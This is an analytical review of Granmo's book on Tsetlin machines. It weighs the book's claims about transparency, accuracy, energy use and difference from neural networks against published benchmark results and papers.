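Ordinary binary notation would need only two features for the same four numbers. But 1 and 2 are 01 and 10 in binary, which is the XOR pattern, so picking out the range from 1 to 2 would take two rules instead of the one needed with a thermometer. Binary would be better for picking out even numbers, but that is of little use for marking off part of an image.

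Each direction gets its own thermometer, so a rule can be limited to a rectangle of window positions. In the 4×4 images, the window has two positions in each direction, so one feature per direction is enough. Adding the vertical feature Y to the circle rule would restrict it to the two lower patches, and adding "not Y" to the two upper ones. On a 28×28 digit, a 10×10 window has 19 positions in each direction, so each thermometer needs 18 features. The literal "not Y6" would then confine a rule to the top six rows of window positions, where it could match the top of a 7 but not the bottom of a 2.

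## Does the book's case against deep learning hold up?

On the book's website, Granmo urges readers to "Avoid Big Tech's black box models, go for full transparency and accessibility". People can see a black box model's answers but can't follow how it reaches them. He mainly criticizes deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of numerical weights. CAIR's *Tsetlin Machine* page describes both the trained machine and its learning process as "easy to follow and explain" and claims competitive accuracy and very low energy use.

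In the abstract of his talk *From Arithmetic- to Logic-based AI*, Granmo adds that models based on correlation are brittle because they can't tell correlation from causation. This criticism also applies to the machine in his book. The feedback in Chapter 2 adjusts the counters according to how often a literal and a class occur together, whether or not one causes the other. The abstract lists causal Tsetlin machines among plans for future research.

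The chapters claim much less than the promotion does. Chapters 2 and 4 argue from small examples, such as rules with two literals and 4×4 images, and include no benchmark comparison with neural networks. They give good reason to believe that small machines are transparent, but the evidence about larger ones comes from research papers, many by Granmo's own group.

### Reading thousands of rules

Two rules are enough to tell circles from crosses in Chapter 4. For handwritten digits, Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues used 8,000 rules per digit with an average of 48 literals each, or about 380,000 literals per digit, in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (2023). *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) calls manual inspection "intractable" for large data sets, which typically produce hundreds or thousands of rules.

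Abeyrathna and colleagues shortened the rules by letting the user set a limit on their length. When a rule longer than the limit matches an example of its own class, it gets Erase Feedback instead of Recognize Feedback and starts to lose literals. Reject Feedback is unchanged and can still push a rule over the limit for a while. The table compares machines without a limit to the most accurate limited machine for each task.

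| Task | Literals per rule, no limit | Accuracy, no limit | Literals per rule, best limit | Accuracy, best limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of question (TREC) | 96.2 | 85.8% | 1.1 | 93.2% |
| Sports news (BBC Sports) | 44.1 | 94.1% | 1.9 | 99.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 27.0 | 84.2% | 4.1 | 87.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 47.7 | 98.3% | 10.8 | 98.4% |

The paper's main result is up to 80 times fewer literals with no loss of accuracy, and on text the accuracy rose. But the limit shortens the rules without reducing their number. The sports news machine still has 8,000 rules, which would take 11 hours to read at five seconds each. Many are probably duplicates, which would reduce the reading time.

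Rules for the question task average 1.1 literals, so most presumably contain only one. The machine is then close to a weighted word list, which is easy to read but makes little use of the "and" rules that the book teaches.

Some tasks need longer rules. With a limit of one literal per rule, accuracy at predicting the winner of the board game Hex fell from 81% to 68%. The same limit cut the convolutional machine's accuracy on digits to 41%. That machine still ended up with 19 literals per rule, because Reject Feedback kept adding literals to rules that were too vague.

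Abeyrathna and colleagues also report a small test in which a variant of the machine sorted images of zeros and ones into clusters without labels, and a person judged whether the resulting rules were recognizable. Without a limit, about 87% of the rules that voted for a cluster were recognizable, but only 34% of those that voted against one. The best limit raised these figures to 89% and 39%. Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and two tighter limits scored slightly worse than no limit.

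Recognizing a digit in a rule is also a weak test of understanding. A doctor or an auditor would need to predict what the machine will do or find a fault in it, and the check didn't measure whether people could do either.

A more modest claim about transparency does hold. For any decision, a user can list every rule that was true and how it voted, and the list fully accounts for the result. Convolution makes this harder because a rule may match anywhere in the image. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) calls interpreting such rules "non-trivial" and proposes a method for it.

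The software by Thambawita and colleagues can summarize a whole model by mapping how much each pixel matters for each digit. A map is much quicker to read than 20,000 rules, but it doesn't show which pixels have to occur together.

A rule can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. It may include a literal only because that literal is common, as happened with the uninformative literal in Chapter 2.

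### Accuracy beyond handwritten digits

In 2019, the convolutional machine reached 99.4% on MNIST, 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothes) and 96.3% on Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). These figures come from a summary in *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

Colour photographs proved much harder. *Drop Clause* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), which Granmo co-wrote, said more research was needed to close the "accuracy gap" between logic-based methods and deep neural networks. In *TMComposites* (2023), Granmo wrote that the Tsetlin machine "struggles" to match the best results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

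His remedy was to combine several machines that receive the same image in different forms. In the CIFAR-10 test, one machine gets a black-and-white version of each colour channel, two get colour levels, and one gets the directions of edges. The composite rescales their votes and adds them up. The four machines score between 57% and 64% separately and 75.1% together. In *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) added more machines and raised this to 82.8%.

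| Model | Year | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsetlin machine | 2020 | about 61% |
| Machine with randomly dropped rules | 2023 | 75.1% |
| Composite of four machines | 2023 | 75.1% |
| Composite from the optimized toolbox | 2024 | 82.8% |
| Graph Tsetlin machine | 2026 | 70.3% |
| Maxout, a neural network | 2013 | 86.8% |

The best of these Tsetlin machines, the 2024 composite, is four points below a neural network from 2013, and later networks do better still. Composites are also harder to read, because a person has to combine the rules of several machines, and some of those rules are about edge directions instead of pixels.

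The gap is smaller for text. On the IMDb film reviews, Sharma and colleagues' Tsetlin machine reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for BERT-Large, a neural language model from 2018. The Tsetlin machine therefore made nearly twice as many mistakes. On R8, a set of news articles in eight categories, it beat BERT-Large by 98.9% to 96.0%.

The newer design in Hnilov's *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) needs far fewer rules. It gives a rule with some false literals a reduced vote instead of none, and gets 90.2% accuracy on IMDb with one rule per class. But a single rule covering every kind of positive review is presumably long. Because it can be partly true, it also works more like a scorecard than like the book's "if ... then" rules.

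The strength of the neural network chosen for comparison matters a lot. On Amazon product ratings with 20% noise, Hnilov reports 85.2% for his machine and 66.2% for a graph neural network, which learns from connections between items. In the May 2026 version of *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, a graph neural network scores 83.5% on the same data at the same noise level, ahead of the paper's own graph Tsetlin machine at 78.7%. Against this stronger network, Hnilov's lead would shrink from 19 points to less than two.

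*The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* also compares models at identifying viruses from their genetic sequences. Its abstract highlights that the graph Tsetlin machine trains about 2.5 times faster than a graph neural network, which was slightly more accurate. But another neural network, a BiLSTM-CNN, was also slightly more accurate than the Tsetlin machine (95.4% to 95.1%) and trained in 33 seconds, while the Tsetlin machine took 84. The BiLSTM-CNN had the advantage of processing examples in batches, whereas the Tsetlin machine processed them one at a time.

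Small medical data sets may suit the method better. *AI-Based Clinical Rule Discovery for NMIBC Recurrence through Tsetlin Machines* (Abbas, Heer and Adhikari, 2025) used data from 330 patients to predict whether bladder cancer would return after treatment. A model gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the recurrences and raises few false alarms. The Tsetlin machine's F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), 0.60 for logistic regression, and about 0.4 for the risk tables that doctors use.

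The Tsetlin machine does much better than the risk tables, but 330 patients are too few for the difference between 0.80 and 0.78 to mean much. None of the other methods is a neural network, so the result supports the machine as a readable tool for small tables of data but provides little evidence about deep learning.

### What the low-energy chip can do

Granmo's boldest claim is about energy. In the November 2023 Reddit thread, he wrote that the machine excels on small, low-power devices, where it can use up to 10,000 times less energy and run 1,000 times faster. As support, he linked to the website of a company called Mignon.

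The 2025 chip by Tunheim and colleagues is a more careful test, because they built it and measured it. It classifies 60,300 images per second and uses 8.6 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for each. Its 128 rules and their weights fit into 5,632 bytes. Its accuracy is 97.4% on MNIST, 84.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 82.6% on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of Japanese characters. Its error rate on the Japanese characters is about 17%, compared with under 4% for the best large machine, so the low energy use and the high accuracy come from different models.

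The comparison with neural networks is also much closer than 10,000 to one. Tunheim and colleagues list a neural-network chip that uses 3.32 nanojoules per MNIST image, less than half as much as the Tsetlin chip, at 97.9% accuracy. That chip is analog and benefits from a newer manufacturing process. Analog circuits are more sensitive to temperature and supply voltage than digital ones. Among fully digital chips with similar MNIST accuracy, the Tsetlin chip had the lowest reported energy use.

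Hardware alone can make a large difference to energy use. An earlier version of the same design on a reprogrammable chip used 13.3 microjoules per image, about 1,500 times as much. A claim of 10,000-fold savings therefore means little unless both methods run on comparable hardware.

The 8.6 nanojoules cover only the chip's core. The chip's external connections drew more power than the core (0.76 milliwatts against 0.52), although a finished product could avoid some of this by building the core into a larger chip. The team also converted the test images to black and white beforehand.

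For colour photographs, Tunheim and colleagues estimate that a larger Tsetlin chip could classify CIFAR-10 images with 79% accuracy, using 1.9 microjoules per image. An existing neural-network chip uses 3.8 microjoules and gets 86%. If the estimate is right, the Tsetlin chip would use half the energy but make 50% more mistakes.

### How different is it from a neural network?

Granmo presents the machine as a fundamental shift from arithmetic to logic. But Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022), in *On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron*, show that part of it closely resembles the perceptron, a 1958 forerunner of today's neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In a weighted Tsetlin machine, each rule has a whole-number weight and counts for that many votes when it is true.

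The proof treats the rules as the perceptron's inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. After a mistake, a perceptron adds each input to its weight or subtracts it, depending on the correct answer. The weight of a true rule therefore changes by 1, and the weight of a false rule stays the same. A weighted Tsetlin machine makes the same changes, adding 1 to a rule's weight when the rule is true of an example of its own class and subtracting 1 when it is true of an example of another class. Sharma and colleagues complete the match by turning the Vote Margin, which the programmer normally sets, into a threshold that the machine learns.

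The proof covers only the weights. The paper only conjectures that the rules always learn suitable patterns. Even for the weights, the equivalence is looser than the title suggests. The standard proof that a perceptron converges assumes that its inputs have a fixed meaning and that it updates only after mistakes. In a Tsetlin machine, the rules change along with the weights, and a correct answer can still trigger an update if the winning side leads by less than T.

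Sharma and colleagues reply that the rules set their machine apart. A Tsetlin machine can learn exclusive or, which a single perceptron can't. On a small data set of iris flowers, their machine scored 96%, compared with 94% for a neural network with one hidden layer and 89% for a perceptron. Granmo's case for transparency still holds, since it rests on the readable rules. The contrast between logic and arithmetic is weaker, because the final decision is a weighted sum.

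The iris example shows why that sum matters. For each species, Sharma and colleagues join the ten highest-weighted positive rules with "or" and simplify the result into one formula. But a flower with feature 10 true and features 11 and 14 false would satisfy all three formulas. The formulas leave out the weights and the votes against each species, so they can't replace the model.

Both methods can also overfit, meaning they learn accidental details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. In *Increasing the Inference and Learning Speed of Tsetlin Machines with Clause Indexing* (2020), Gorji, Granmo and colleagues contrasted the Tsetlin machine with error-minimizing methods, which they called "prone to overfitting". Two years later, Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that a Tsetlin machine could reach 100% accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10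 with 100 classes, and then do worse on new images.

In the November 2023 thread, Granmo called overfitting the Tsetlin machine's biggest challenge, "just like neural networks before us". He attributed this to the machine's ability to express too many patterns, and said research was making progress.

One remedy, *Drop Clause*, adapts dropout, a neural network technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Drop Clause ignores a random selection of rules for a whole pass through the data, so the remaining rules have to learn the patterns that the ignored ones covered. On CIFAR-100, dropping half of the rules raised accuracy on new images from 35.5% to 45.2%. Simply using fewer rules would have made the machine easier to read, but it reduced accuracy.

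### The gap to language models

The black boxes that most people now use are large language models, which write text and code and answer questions on almost any subject. No Tsetlin machine comes close to doing this. Some of the machines that Thambawita and colleagues tested have 640,000 rules and about a billion counters, but they only recognize handwritten digits. In 2023, Granmo already put the largest conventional models at trillions of parameters, thousands of times the number of counters in those machines.

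Tsetlin machines for text usually receive only a list of which words occur, without their meanings. *Clusters are All You Need* (2026) tries to add some information about meaning. A neural language model such as BERT groups texts by meaning, and a Tsetlin machine learns to recognize the groups. The words this machine identifies as most typical of each group become extra features for a second Tsetlin machine. People can read the final rules, but those rules depend partly on groups produced by a black-box model.

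Granmo is right that large neural networks are hard to understand. Researchers have many methods for explaining a network's answers afterwards, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result. But *Drop Clause* cites evidence that such explanations are fragile. Imperceptible changes to an image may leave the network's answer the same but produce a very different explanation.

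The paper also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who warns that explanations added to a black box afterwards can be inaccurate. She recommends using a model that people can understand directly. That is good advice for predicting a relapse from a short table of patient data, if a small set of rules predicts about as well as a black box, but it doesn't help with tasks that only a large language model can do.
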